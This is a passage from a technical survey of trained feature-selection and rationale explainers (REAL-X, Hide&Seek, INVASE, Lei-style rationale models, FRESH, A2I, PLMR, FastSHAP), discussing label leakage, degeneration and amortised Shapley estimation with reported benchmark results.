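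Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this is why REAL-X's predictions get worse so quickly as λ rises and the masks become sparser. The effect on the explanations appears when they add irrelevant features. They scored selections by F1, which combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant, and equals 100 for a perfect selection. On a problem where two of 11 features matter, REAL-X found both, and about 9 percent of its selections were irrelevant. With 89 more irrelevant features, its F1 was only 48. DiET, a method for adjusting a finished predictor, partly avoids this difficulty by training on a narrower set of masks.

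REAL-X also tends to select more features than it needs. In the experiments by Jethani and colleagues on the three switch datasets, 10.7, 6.3 and 2.6 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3, 3.1 and 1.1 percent for INVASE. They attribute this to the requirement that the predictor work from random selections. For many purposes this is a good tradeoff, because a reader can discount an extra feature more easily than notice that the feature controlling all the others is missing.

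Senetaire and colleagues found a more serious problem, in which the selector chose pixels irrelevant to the answer. They placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of a piece of clothing, in random order, and trained models to name the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing side is an error, because the clothing is unrelated to the digit. They trained REAL-X's kind of predictor with several constants in place of hidden pixels and let the selector keep 5 percent of the image. With most of the constants, the selector chose pixels on the clothing side. With the constant at −1, it selected pixels in the shape of the digit on both sides.

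The argument for REAL-X depends on the predictor returning the true probability given the visible pixels. A real network only approximates this, and the approximation may be poor on masks unlike those in training. An image classifier that has learned to recognize digits through random speckle can presumably also recognize a digit when the mask itself forms the outline, even though it wasn't trained to read labels from masks. Jethani and colleagues write that REAL-X's predictor "cannot make accurate predictions" from selections that encode the label. This is true of an ideal predictor, but Senetaire and colleagues' pictures suggest that a trained one sometimes can.

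The choice of constant mattered a lot in these tests. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the range of the real values but used zero in their own experiments. On synthetic tables, Senetaire and colleagues got the best selections with zero, which was each feature's average. On the digit and clothing pictures, zero did poorly and 3, which is outside the pixels' range of 0 to 1, worked best. A user of REAL-X who doesn't know the relevant features in advance has no obvious way to tell which constant is right.

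### What to put in place of a hidden feature

The trouble with constants suggests using realistic values instead. Suppose the loan applicant's income and debt are visible, and her job tenure and missed payments need replacing. The main options are:

| Replacement | Job tenure and missed payments become |
|---|---|
| Constant | Zero years and zero missed payments |
| Independent draws | Tenure from one random applicant, missed payments from another |
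| Marginal draw | Both figures from the same random applicant |
| Conditional draw | Both figures from an applicant with similar income and debt |

A predictor can recognize a constant more easily than any other replacement for a hidden feature. A single random draw looks like an ordinary value, but drawing each feature independently can produce combinations that no real applicant has, such as an age of 25 and 30 years in the same job. A marginal draw, as in interventional Shapley values, keeps the hidden features consistent with each other but not with the visible ones. Conditional draws, as in observational Shapley values, avoid this mismatch, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that they change the question the explanation answers. They also require a model of how every subset of features depends on every other, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value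 feature attributions* (2022) lists the difficulty of estimating these dependencies as one of the two main drawbacks of conditional draws.

A randomly drawn replacement can still reveal the original value. According to *Explaining by Removing*, when LIME removes a categorical feature in tabular data, it draws the replacement from every category except the original. A yes-or-no feature is therefore always replaced with its opposite. This may do no harm when LIME explains a finished model, but in joint training the predictor could learn to decode the original value from the replacement.

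Senetaire and colleagues compared replacement values while keeping the selector, the gradient estimator and the number of selected features the same. They tested zeros under joint training, zeros under REAL-X's training, and random draws under joint training. On the synthetic switch datasets, when the selector could keep about as many features as mattered, random draws gave the best selections in most cases, and the selector reliably included the switch feature. On the digit and clothing pictures, when the selector kept about 10 percent of the image, it chose the fewest pixels on the wrong side with draws from a statistical model of the images.

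But random draws and constants performed about equally well on photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether the person was smiling. It also made little difference whether the replacement pixels came from a network trained to fill in missing parts of faces or from other people's photographs. The smile task has no switch, and its evidence is nearly always in the same part of the picture, so encoding may have had little benefit there.

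### Hide&Seek: replacing part of each feature

Hide&Seek combines random replacement with a way around the coin flips that make selectors hard to train. Its selector, a network called Hide, gives each feature j a mask value mⱼ anywhere between 0 and 1. The predictor, called Seek, then receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

where xⱼ is the real value and x̂ⱼ is the same feature's value in a randomly chosen row of the training data. Each feature gets its own random row, so these are independent draws.

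Suppose the applicant earns 60,000, the random row has an income of 30,000, and Hide gives income a mask value of 0.9. Seek then receives 0.9 × 60,000 + 0.1 × 30,000 = 57,000. If the applicant has missed 0 payments, the random row has 3, and the mask value is 0.1, Seek receives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Seek therefore gets most of the information about the applicant's income but little about their missed payments. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

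A small change in mⱼ causes a small change in zⱼ, so backpropagation runs from the prediction through the blended values to Hide's weights. A single loss trains both networks:

−log q(y | z) + λₜ × (average mask value)

The sparsity weight λₜ grows during training. In pass t out of T,

λₜ = (t/T)² × λmax

With 500 passes and λmax = 0.3, as in the synthetic experiments, the weight is 0.012 after 100 passes, 0.075 after 250 and 0.3 at the end.

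The exclusive-or problem shows why it helps to start with a small penalty and raise it gradually. The two coins are useful only together, and only once the predictor has learned to combine them. Early in joint training, selecting them incurs the penalty without improving the prediction, so a selector under a strong penalty learns to leave them out. The predictor then rarely receives the pairs it needs to learn the rule, and neither network improves. If the penalty weight starts near zero, the predictor can learn the rule first and the selector can remove the irrelevant features afterwards.

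Ellinson and colleagues compared schedules by changing the exponent, averaging over six datasets and 20 runs of each. When the weight rose with the square root of t, Hide&Seek found 38 percent of the relevant features. It found 78 percent with a linear rise and 98 percent with the quadratic one, where only 2.5 percent of selections were irrelevant. With higher exponents, it found slightly more, but at the fifth power 6.7 percent of selections were irrelevant. All these runs used the same λmax, so a lower exponent meant a larger total penalty over training. A smaller λmax might therefore have improved some of the worst results.

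### Can the pair still cheat?

In the old code for the two coins, the selector shows only coin 1 for label 0 and only coin 2 for label 1. If a fresh random flip replaces the hidden coin, the predictor always receives two ordinary-looking coins. If it receives 0 and 1, the original coins may have been 0 and 0, with the second replaced, or 0 and 1, with the first replaced. These two cases are equally likely and have different labels. The other three combinations are just as ambiguous, so the code carries no information about the label.

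Real features are rarely as independent as coins. When features are correlated, a predictor could in principle learn which combinations are normal and treat an odd one as a sign of replacement, though this is much harder than learning to recognize a zero. Blending adds another clue because it can produce impossible values, such as 2.7 missed payments. Ellinson and colleagues therefore claim a theoretical guarantee only for an idealized version, in which each mask value is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacements are conditional draws. The predictor's inputs would then have the same distribution as real data, so it couldn't tell a replaced value from an original.

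Even that argument has a gap, because it treats the set of hidden features as fixed, while the selector chooses the set after seeing all the values. Suppose a third coin is unrelated to the label. The selector could keep this coin when it equals the label and replace it with a fresh flip when it doesn't. The flip is a perfect conditional draw, since the coins are independent. But the third coin now matches the label 75 percent of the time, so the predictor can learn to rely on it. This way of encoding the label is noisy, and at any λ below 0.35 it scores lower than an honest explanation. Conditional draws therefore greatly reduce what the selector gains by leaking the label, but they don't rule out leaks.

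Ellinson and colleagues tried *knockoffs* as a substitute for conditional draws and raise the same difficulty about them. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built so that swapping originals for copies leaves the overall distribution unchanged. That property holds only if the set of swaps is chosen in advance, without looking at the data. Knockoffs also brought no practical benefit. On five of six datasets, the share of relevant features found was about the same as with independent draws, and on the sixth it fell from 98 to 89 percent.

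Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that a choice of features reveals nothing beyond those features' values exactly when the probability of choosing a mask depends only on the values the mask keeps. Changing a hidden value or the label must not change that probability. A selector that reads the whole input before choosing generally breaks this condition, as the selectors in REAL-X and Hide&Seek do. Oosterhuis and colleagues accept that REAL-X's random masks help, but argue that they don't solve the underlying problem.

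Their own method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop and, if not, which features to reveal next. It can't hide a feature again. For the patient with chest pain, it might reveal troponin, see that the value is abnormal, reveal the heart images and stop. Troponin has to appear in the explanation because the selector had to reveal it before using it to decide what to reveal next. The drawback is that the selector can't see the whole input when it chooses features. On the digit and clothing pictures, it would often have to reveal some of the clothing before it could tell where the digit was.

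### How the methods compare

In 20 runs on each of the three synthetic switch datasets, REAL-X always selected the switch feature, and Hide&Seek's median selection rate for it was also 100 percent. Hide&Seek was better on the remaining features. It found 97 to 99 percent of all relevant features, and 3 to 4 percent of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 88 to 98 percent and 4 to 15 percent for REAL-X.

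In the speed test where INVASE took almost 79 minutes, Hide&Seek took 5 seconds and REAL-X 76 seconds. The networks differed greatly in size, with about 3,000 adjustable weights in Hide&Seek, 57,000 in REAL-X and 100,000 in INVASE, so the training method doesn't account for all of the difference. The difference still matters to a user who has to try many values of λ.

In the correlation experiment where INVASE's results were so erratic, Hide&Seek selected the switch feature for at least 99.4 percent of inputs at every correlation level from 0 to 0.9, and REAL-X did so for at least 96.7 percent. Correlation should be Hide&Seek's weak point because it makes independently drawn values easier to spot. At a correlation of 0.9, such a value often stands out from the ten others, but the predictor apparently never learned to exploit this.

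Real correlations were harder to handle. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose bills from one month to the next are closely related, and generated artificial labels so that the relevant features were known. The median F1 scores over 20 runs were:

| Rule that generates the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
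| Sum of four squares | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Mixed formula with four features | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Age decides between product and squares | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age decides between product and mixed formula | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age decides between squares and mixed formula | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE did best in two of the three settings without a switch, one of them by a wide margin. Hide&Seek did best in all three settings with a switch, but between 28 and 39 percent of the features it selected there were irrelevant. The old code doesn't explain these irrelevant features, because it leaves features out. At predicting which customers actually defaulted, Hide&Seek and INVASE were equally good and REAL-X was slightly worse.

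REAL-X is sometimes the more selective method. In a test on Californian housing data, where longitude decided which of three formulas generated the label, 10 percent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 17 percent for Hide&Seek. But REAL-X found 79 percent of the relevant features, while Hide&Seek found 97 percent.

The evidence on Hide&Seek for images is limited. Ellinson and colleagues trained several methods to tell 3s from 8s and examined the patches each method marked as most important. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the explanations look right, and the study did not evaluate the selections with a test like EVAL-X.

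### When to use which

Hide&Seek is the better starting point for tables of mostly numerical features, especially those with many columns of which only a few are likely to matter for any one row. It is quick enough to rerun with different settings. With 100 features, averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90 percent of the columns, gave a higher F1 than REAL-X on all six synthetic datasets. Hide&Seek is less suited to categories and counts, because a blend of two categories is meaningless and a fractional count reveals that the value was replaced. When columns are closely related, as monthly bills are, its selections need checking for irrelevant features.

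REAL-X makes more sense when the predictor must not be able to learn from the selector, for instance because an auditor will rely on the explanations. It also has stronger evidence on medical images, and its predictor can be trained once and reused for selectors with different values of λ. It works best when the explanations keep a substantial part of the input, since very sparse masks are rare in the predictor's training. Users should check whether the selections change when they try several replacement constants.

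INVASE did well on the credit data when no feature acted as a switch, but people who need an explanation method seldom know in advance whether one does. If the explanation must reveal nothing about the features it leaves out, neither remedy is sufficient, and a step-by-step selector such as SUWR is safer.

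## Selecting words from text: rationale models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trained a selector and a predictor together on text two years before L2X, and most later rationale models follow its design. In text, unlike in tables, neighbouring words form phrases, which are easier to read than scattered words, and people can mark the phrases that justify a label. Researchers can then compare a model's rationale with the marked phrases.

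The selector, which papers on text usually call the generator, samples masks over the words and learns from the results much as INVASE's selector does. Nobody tells it which words are right. Both networks learn from the labels alone, by minimizing the average of

squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a place where the mask changes from dropping words to keeping them, or back. In "The plot is dull and the film is far too long", keeping "dull" and "far too long" takes four words and three switches. Keeping "plot", "dull", "film" and "long" also takes four words, but seven switches, so the last term favours the first, more readable selection.

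Lei and colleagues tested this on a collection of 1.5 million beer reviews, whose writers had rated aspects such as look, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). In about 1,000 reviews, annotators had labelled the aspect each sentence described. When the model predicted the rating for look, 96 percent of the words it selected came from sentences about look, and the figures for smell and palate were 95 and 80 percent. A model that used attention weights to choose words scored 81, 88 and 65 percent.

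The task is fairly easy, however. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that most reviews cover each aspect in a single sentence with a clear opinion. A selector can find that sentence by its topic without working out which words express the opinion.

### What the design guarantees

The predictor never receives the dropped words. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion" and conclude that unselected words do not contribute to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole model, because the selector read every word before choosing.

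*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment model that selects "very" and outputs 1 when a review contains "very good". For "not good", it selects "not" and outputs −0.8. When "good" appears without either word before it, the model selects "good" and outputs 0.8. Otherwise it selects nothing and outputs 0. For "The movie is very good", the rationale is "very", although the score depends just as much on "good".

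Camburu's check is to run the rationale through the whole model again. When the input is only "very", the selector selects nothing and the output falls from 1 to 0, which exposes the problem. But some codes would pass this check. Suppose the rationale is a single full stop, which the predictor has learned to associate with "positive". If the selector keeps the full stop when that is the only input, the second run gives the same answer as the first.

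### How a full stop becomes a rationale

Yu, Chang and colleagues use *degeneration* for rationales that encode the label in trivial material, such as punctuation or the position of a word. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, every review contains a full stop, and the selector may keep only a word or two. The selector could then encode the label by keeping the full stop only in positive reviews.

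1. Early in training, the selector's choices are close to random. By chance, it keeps the full stop in 60 percent of positive reviews and 40 percent of negative ones.
2. The predictor learns from these selections that a full stop means "positive" with a probability of 0.60.
3. For a positive review, the full stop now scores log 0.60 = −0.51, which is better than the −0.69 of a pure guess. It may also score better than "lovely golden colour", because the predictor has rarely received that phrase and hasn't learned what it indicates. For a negative review, the full stop scores log 0.40 = −0.92.
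4. The selector therefore keeps the full stop more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones. Once the rates reach 90 and 10 percent, the predictor's probability rises to 0.90 and the score for positive reviews to −0.11, which strengthens the habit further.

The pair can also get stuck without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this *interlocking* and illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which A is more informative than B. Their example scores, where higher is better, are:

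| | Predictor has learned from A | Predictor has learned from B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks B | −20 | −2 |

If both networks start with B, they score −2. Changing only the selector lowers the score to −10, and changing only the predictor lowers it to −20, so neither changes, even though they would score higher if both switched to A.

They also prove that this trap results from the objective itself. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selector's probability of picking A. If the predictor is always the best one for the current selector, the loss at each probability is the lowest of many such lines, which together form a concave curve. The low points of a concave curve are at its ends, so "always pick B" can be a local minimum that small training steps don't leave.

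### Remedies that bring in more of the text

If the rationale is only a full stop, the real evidence must be among the rejected words. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore add a *complement predictor*, which learns to predict the label from those words. The selector pays a penalty of

max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the rationale predictor's loss by at least the margin h. If the rationale predictor's loss is 0.2, the complement predictor's loss is 0.3 and h is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4, and the selector can reduce it by moving real evidence into the rationale.

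They tested the idea on a selector that seemed especially likely to encode the label in its choice of words, because it first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose them. On short reviews of a beer's look, the predictor was right 87.0 percent of the time from the rationales, but a separate predictor was right 85.8 percent of the time from the rejected words, so nearly all the evidence had stayed outside the rationale. Adding the complement predictor to training cut accuracy from the rejected words to 73.6 percent, while accuracy from the rationales fell only to 85.3 percent. Guessing gives about 51 percent, so the rejected words still held a good deal of evidence, perhaps because rationales averaged only eight words.

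Yu, Zhang and colleagues designed A2R to escape interlocking. Its second predictor receives every word, weighted by the selector's probability of keeping it, and so learns what both sentences indicate. The selector is trained to make both predictors accurate and keep their answers close together, which pushes it from B towards A. After training, A2R discards the second predictor, and the remaining one receives only the selected words.

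In a method called FR, the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into numerical representations. Because the encoder must also work on full texts for the selector, it is harder for the predictor to specialize in odd fragments. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared FR with the standard design on three aspects of beer reviews at three rationale lengths. FR's rationales agreed better with human ones in seven of the nine comparisons, but agreed less well for palate at the two longer lengths.

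*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews two further remedies from earlier work. G-RAT adds a guidance module that steers the selector's choices. INVRAT requires agreement across *environments*, which are groups of training data gathered under different conditions. It deals with correlations in the data. For example, good-looking beers tend to smell good too, so words about smell can predict the rating for look. If that link is weaker in one group, a selector that relies on smell does worse there. But a code based on full stops can work equally well in every group, so INVRAT doesn't rule it out.

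### FRESH: training in separate stages

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the feedback between selector and predictor altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. A support model learns to classify full texts, and a method such as attention or gradients scores the importance of each word.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
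3. A new classifier learns from these extracts alone and gives the final answers.

The importance scores don't have to describe the support model faithfully, because the explanation concerns only the final classifier. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, in every method they compared. The F1 scores for predicting the label, with the best variant of each method, were:

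| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 90 | 74 | 81 |
| News topics (20%) | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Results of medical trials (10%) | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (30%) | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Reading comprehension (20%) | 68 | 64 | 67 |

FRESH's scores also varied less with the random seed. On single sentences, they ranged from 80 to 82, while the jointly trained model's ranged from 47 to 84. Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify film reviews from continuous extracts containing 30 percent of the text. People were right 92 percent of the time with FRESH's extracts and 84 percent with random passages of the same length. Much of their success therefore came from how often a passage that long is enough to tell the reviewer's verdict.

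The extractor never learns from the final classifier, so training can't strengthen an accidental code between them. But FRESH isn't fully disjoint training, since the final classifier learns from the extractor's choices. Those choices come from a model that has read the whole text and learned to predict the label, so they can still carry some information about the label. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier uses it.

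### A spurious correlation in clean data

Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a spurious correlation even in a dataset that has none, although researchers often blame bad rationales on the dataset's own correlations.

They argue that earlier work treated the selected text and its labels as a sample from the data, although one particular selector had filtered them. If every review contains a full stop and half the reviews are positive, the full stop is independent of the label. But the predictor learns only from the selected text, and in the example above, 60 percent of the reviews in which the selector kept the full stop were positive. Two things that are independent in the data can be correlated after this filtering. Training then strengthens the correlation, and degeneration is one result.

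To show the effect, Liu and colleagues removed the accuracy goal from a selector and left only the constraints on length and continuity. The selector then kept roughly random fragments, about 10 percent of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58 percent accurate on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment.

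Two problems weaken this evidence. The 95 percent result did not hold on validation reviews, so the predictor may have just memorized training examples. A predictor trained on full reviews may also do badly on fragments partly because it was not trained on them.

In a second, more direct test, they train an *attacker*, another selector that picks words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review and flip the answer. This fails on a purely negative review if the predictor relies on real praise, because the review contains none. The attacker succeeded on most beer reviews against the standard design.

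A successful attack doesn't always reveal a trivial pattern, though, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism. A reviewer may like a beer's look and dislike its taste, and the attacker can then use the real criticism.

The proposed correction, A2I, uses the attacker during training. The predictor learns to give every class the same probability (50 percent each for two classes) when it receives the attacker's selection. Training alternates between this step and updating the attacker to exploit new weaknesses. With A2I, the attack success rate on beer reviews fell to around 50 percent, about what random answers would give.

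The correction also weakens real evidence that appears in both classes. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a given phrase of praise, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that do. If the selector picks the phrase from every positive review that has it and the attacker from every negative one, the predictor's probability for "positive" settles at

1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂)

For a phrase in 80 percent of positive and 20 percent of negative reviews, this is 0.90. Liu and colleagues show that it never falls below 0.75 as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the predictor can still use praise. But the same formula gives 0.75 for a full stop that appears in every review. In this calculation, A2I makes the code less rewarding than good evidence but doesn't eliminate it. The low attack success rate suggests that training usually moved from the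 code to better evidence.

Liu and colleagues tested A2I on six text datasets, three from beer reviews and three from hotel reviews. For beer, they used a version from which Lei and colleagues had removed correlations between aspects. They measured the overlap between the selected words and those marked by people as an F1 score. With GRUs, small networks that read a text word by word, and about 10 percent of words selected, the scores were:

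| Dataset | Standard | Standard + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer: smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I also raised every score when rationales made up 20 or 30 percent of the text in beer reviews. Each text experiment used a single random seed, so the smallest gains may be chance, but the consistency across datasets and rationale lengths is encouraging. On two graph datasets, where rationales are groups of nodes, the gains were 1.4 to 3.6 points over five seeds, which is less than the uncorrected models' variation between seeds.

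Liu and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, extract rationales after fine-tuning or after seeing two examples. At the 10 percent length, the better A2I model beat both versions of Llama on three of the six datasets. This comparison is rough because Llama's rationales had no length limit.

### What changes with pretrained language models

A stronger language model might be expected to choose better words, but Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. These are F1 scores for agreement with human rationales about smell, on the original beer reviews with their correlations left in:

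| Method | One-layer GRU | Three-layer GRU | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| INVRAT | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

For 48 percent of test reviews, the standard design with BERT predicted the right label from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the words people had marked and was at least 30 percent punctuation and words like "the" and "of".

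Yuan and colleagues trace this to how BERT represents words. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every word's representation, so the representations become more alike. The researchers measured how much the representations within a text vary, and found that this variation drops sharply at the final layer in BERT and two similar models. A selector that uses that layer cannot easily distinguish "delicious" from "the", and a powerful predictor can learn to get the right label from either. BERT also picks up more of the correlations between aspects. A BERT classifier trained only to predict ratings for look was better than an equally accurate GRU at predicting ratings for smell and palate.

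The PLMR method splits a pretrained model into two parts. In BERT, the first seven of the 12 layers choose the words, before the representations become too similar, and the last two of these discard irrelevant words in steps. The remaining layers make the prediction from the chosen words, called the rationale. During training, they also predict from the full text, and an extra loss term penalizes the model when the prediction from the rationale is worse.

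When selecting about 10 percent of words, PLMR scored 56.8 for look, 64.0 for smell and 50.2 for palate, compared with 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1 for the best earlier BERT-based method. Without the full-text training, PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the gain comes from how it selects words.

However, the split may weaken the original guarantee. By the seventh layer, the representation of a kept word contains information from the words around it. If the prediction layers receive these representations instead of the bare words, dropped words can still affect the answer. FRESH doesn't have this problem, because its final classifier takes only the extracted text as input.

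A2I also helps with BERT, raising FR's score for look from 26.4 to 33.6. That is still well below the GRU version's 57.7, though the BERT runs also left out the penalty for broken-up rationales.

### Can any of these remedies rule out degeneration?

Yu, Chang and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim. They prove that a rationale is a global optimum of their objective if it is sufficient, short and continuous, and if the rejected words contain clearly less information about the label than the rationale does. But training may not reach that optimum, and such a rationale may not exist. For example, if a review praises a beer three times and the rationale has room for only one phrase, the label can still be predicted from the rejected words.

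Zheng and colleagues argued in 2022, on philosophical and experimental grounds, that degeneration is more complex than researchers had assumed and that some remedies are not guaranteed to prevent it. Liu and colleagues cite this paper and agree, saying that earlier remedies treated the symptom but left its cause unexplained.

The sceptics have the better case, because all of these methods choose words using the full text. This generally breaks Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition for a selection that leaks nothing, so none of the methods can, in principle, rule out a code.

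The experiments can't settle the matter either, because most of them score rationales by their overlap with words that people marked. This score would detect a selector that keeps only a full stop, but not one that signals the label by keeping the first of two relevant phrases in positive reviews and the second in negative ones, since both phrases look like good reasons.

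## Training a fast explainer for a fixed predictor

If the predictor is finished before the explainer starts training, the explainer can't distort the predictor's answers and the two can't develop a shared code. But the main reason to train an explainer this way is speed. KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method for estimating Shapley values, needs more than 100,000 runs of a large image classifier before its scores for a single image stabilise. An amortised explainer moves this work into training and then needs one pass per image. However, its scores only predict what the slow calculation would return. The difference between the two is the *amortisation error*, which can be large for some inputs even when it is small on average.

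### Shapley values

Suppose a predictor with two features outputs 0 when it sees neither, 0.4 when it sees only the first, 0.1 when it sees only the second, and 0.9 when it sees both. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

| Order | Change from the first feature | Change from the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Second, then first | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
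| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.9, the whole change in the output. The features account for 0.4 and 0.1 of that on their own. The other 0.4 appears only when both are visible, and each feature gets half.

With d features, write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

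where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets. That is 16 for the loan model's four features, but about 10⁵⁹ for an image divided into 196 patches.

### A loss that needs no exact answers

The obvious way to train an explainer is to show it many correct explanations, but those are too expensive to compute. *FastSHAP* avoids them with a second definition of Shapley values, which Charnes and colleagues proved equivalent in 1988. Suppose we try to predict v(S) by starting from the output with nothing visible and adding the score of each feature in S. The Shapley values are the scores that minimize the weighted squared error of this prediction,

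Σ w(S) × (v(S) − v(none) − sum of φᵢ for i in S)²

on condition that all the scores together add up to v(all) − v(none). The sum covers every set except the empty and the full one, and the weights are

w(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

In the two-feature example, only the two single-feature sets remain, and they have equal weights, so we minimize (0.4 − φ₁)² + (0.1 − φ₂)² while keeping φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.9. Without the constraint on the sum, the best scores would be 0.4 and 0.1, which fall 0.4 short of 0.9. Adding 0.2 to each gives the smallest squared error that meets the constraint, and the scores are again 0.6 and 0.3.

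KernelSHAP solves this problem from scratch for every input, using a random sample of sets. FastSHAP replaces the scores φᵢ with the outputs of a network and trains the network to minimize the same error, averaged over inputs, classes and random sets. Suppose a training step draws our loan applicant and the set of income and debt. The predictor outputs 0.45 with no features visible and 0.85 with those two. If the explainer scores income at 0.20 and debt at 0.10, its estimate of the second output is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.75. This is 0.10 too low, so backpropagation raises both scores slightly.

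Because the Shapley values minimize the error for each input separately, a network that minimizes the average error would output exact Shapley values for almost every input. This assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a sufficiently flexible network, so real explainers only approximate these values.

FastSHAP enforces the condition on the sum by spreading any shortfall equally over the features. If the network outputs 0.5 and 0.3 in the two-feature example, the sum is 0.1 too low, and the correction gives 0.55 and 0.35. The squared distance from the true values falls from 0.010 to 0.005. The correction never increases this total distance, although a single score can get worse, as the second does here.

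On US census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.023 when the correction was applied during both training and use, 0.041 when it was applied only after training, and 0.050 without it. A penalty on the shortfall didn't help. The correction makes any set of scores add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

### A surrogate for inputs with gaps

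The loss depends on v(S), the output when some features are hidden, but most predictors need every feature. FastSHAP's default solution is a *surrogate*, a second network trained on randomly masked inputs to match the predictor's outputs for the complete inputs. REAL-X trains its predictor in a similar way, but to match the true labels.

The best possible surrogate outputs the predictor's average output over all inputs that share the visible values. If only an applicant's income is visible, it outputs the loan model's average for people with that income. The surrogate needs one pass to do this, while averaging over random replacement values takes many. It also reduces the problem of unfamiliar gaps in the input, because it was trained on inputs with gaps.

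FastSHAP samples masks with probability proportional to w(S), whereas REAL-X includes each feature independently with probability 1/2. FastSHAP's sampling favours very small and very large sets, so the surrogate is trained on the kinds of masks it will receive during the explainer's training.

### How accurate and how fast

The FastSHAP paper compares its method with sampling methods on census, news and bankruptcy data, using long KernelSHAP runs as the correct answer. To match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per input, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500.

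The correct Shapley values could not be computed for photographs, so the methods were compared by hiding or keeping the pixels each ranked highest and measuring how often a separate network still gave the classifier's original answer. A lower score is better for hiding and a higher one for keeping. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP scored 0.51 for hiding and 0.79 for keeping. KernelSHAP with the same surrogate scored 0.61 and 0.82, so it did worse than FastSHAP on hiding but better on keeping.

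The difference in speed was much larger. Explaining 1,000 Imagenette photographs took 2.4 seconds with FastSHAP and about 18 hours with KernelSHAP. Training FastSHAP took about two and a half hours, so it saved time overall after roughly 130 photographs. On CIFAR-10, a larger set of small images, training took almost 12 hours, and FastSHAP saved time after about 1,500 images. The number of explanations needed to make up for training time depends heavily on which method the explainer replaces. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that another trained image explainer, which needed about 4.5 hours of training on four graphics processors, saved time after 1,190 explanations compared with one slower method and after 19,190 compared with another.

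Researchers now use the approach for many kinds of models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies FastSHAP to models that answer questions about images, for which KernelSHAP can need thousands of model runs per input. In *GRAIL* (2026), an amortised explainer for heart recordings cut the time to explain each heartbeat about 1,000-fold, from 17.9 seconds to roughly 18 milliseconds.

### Vision transformers

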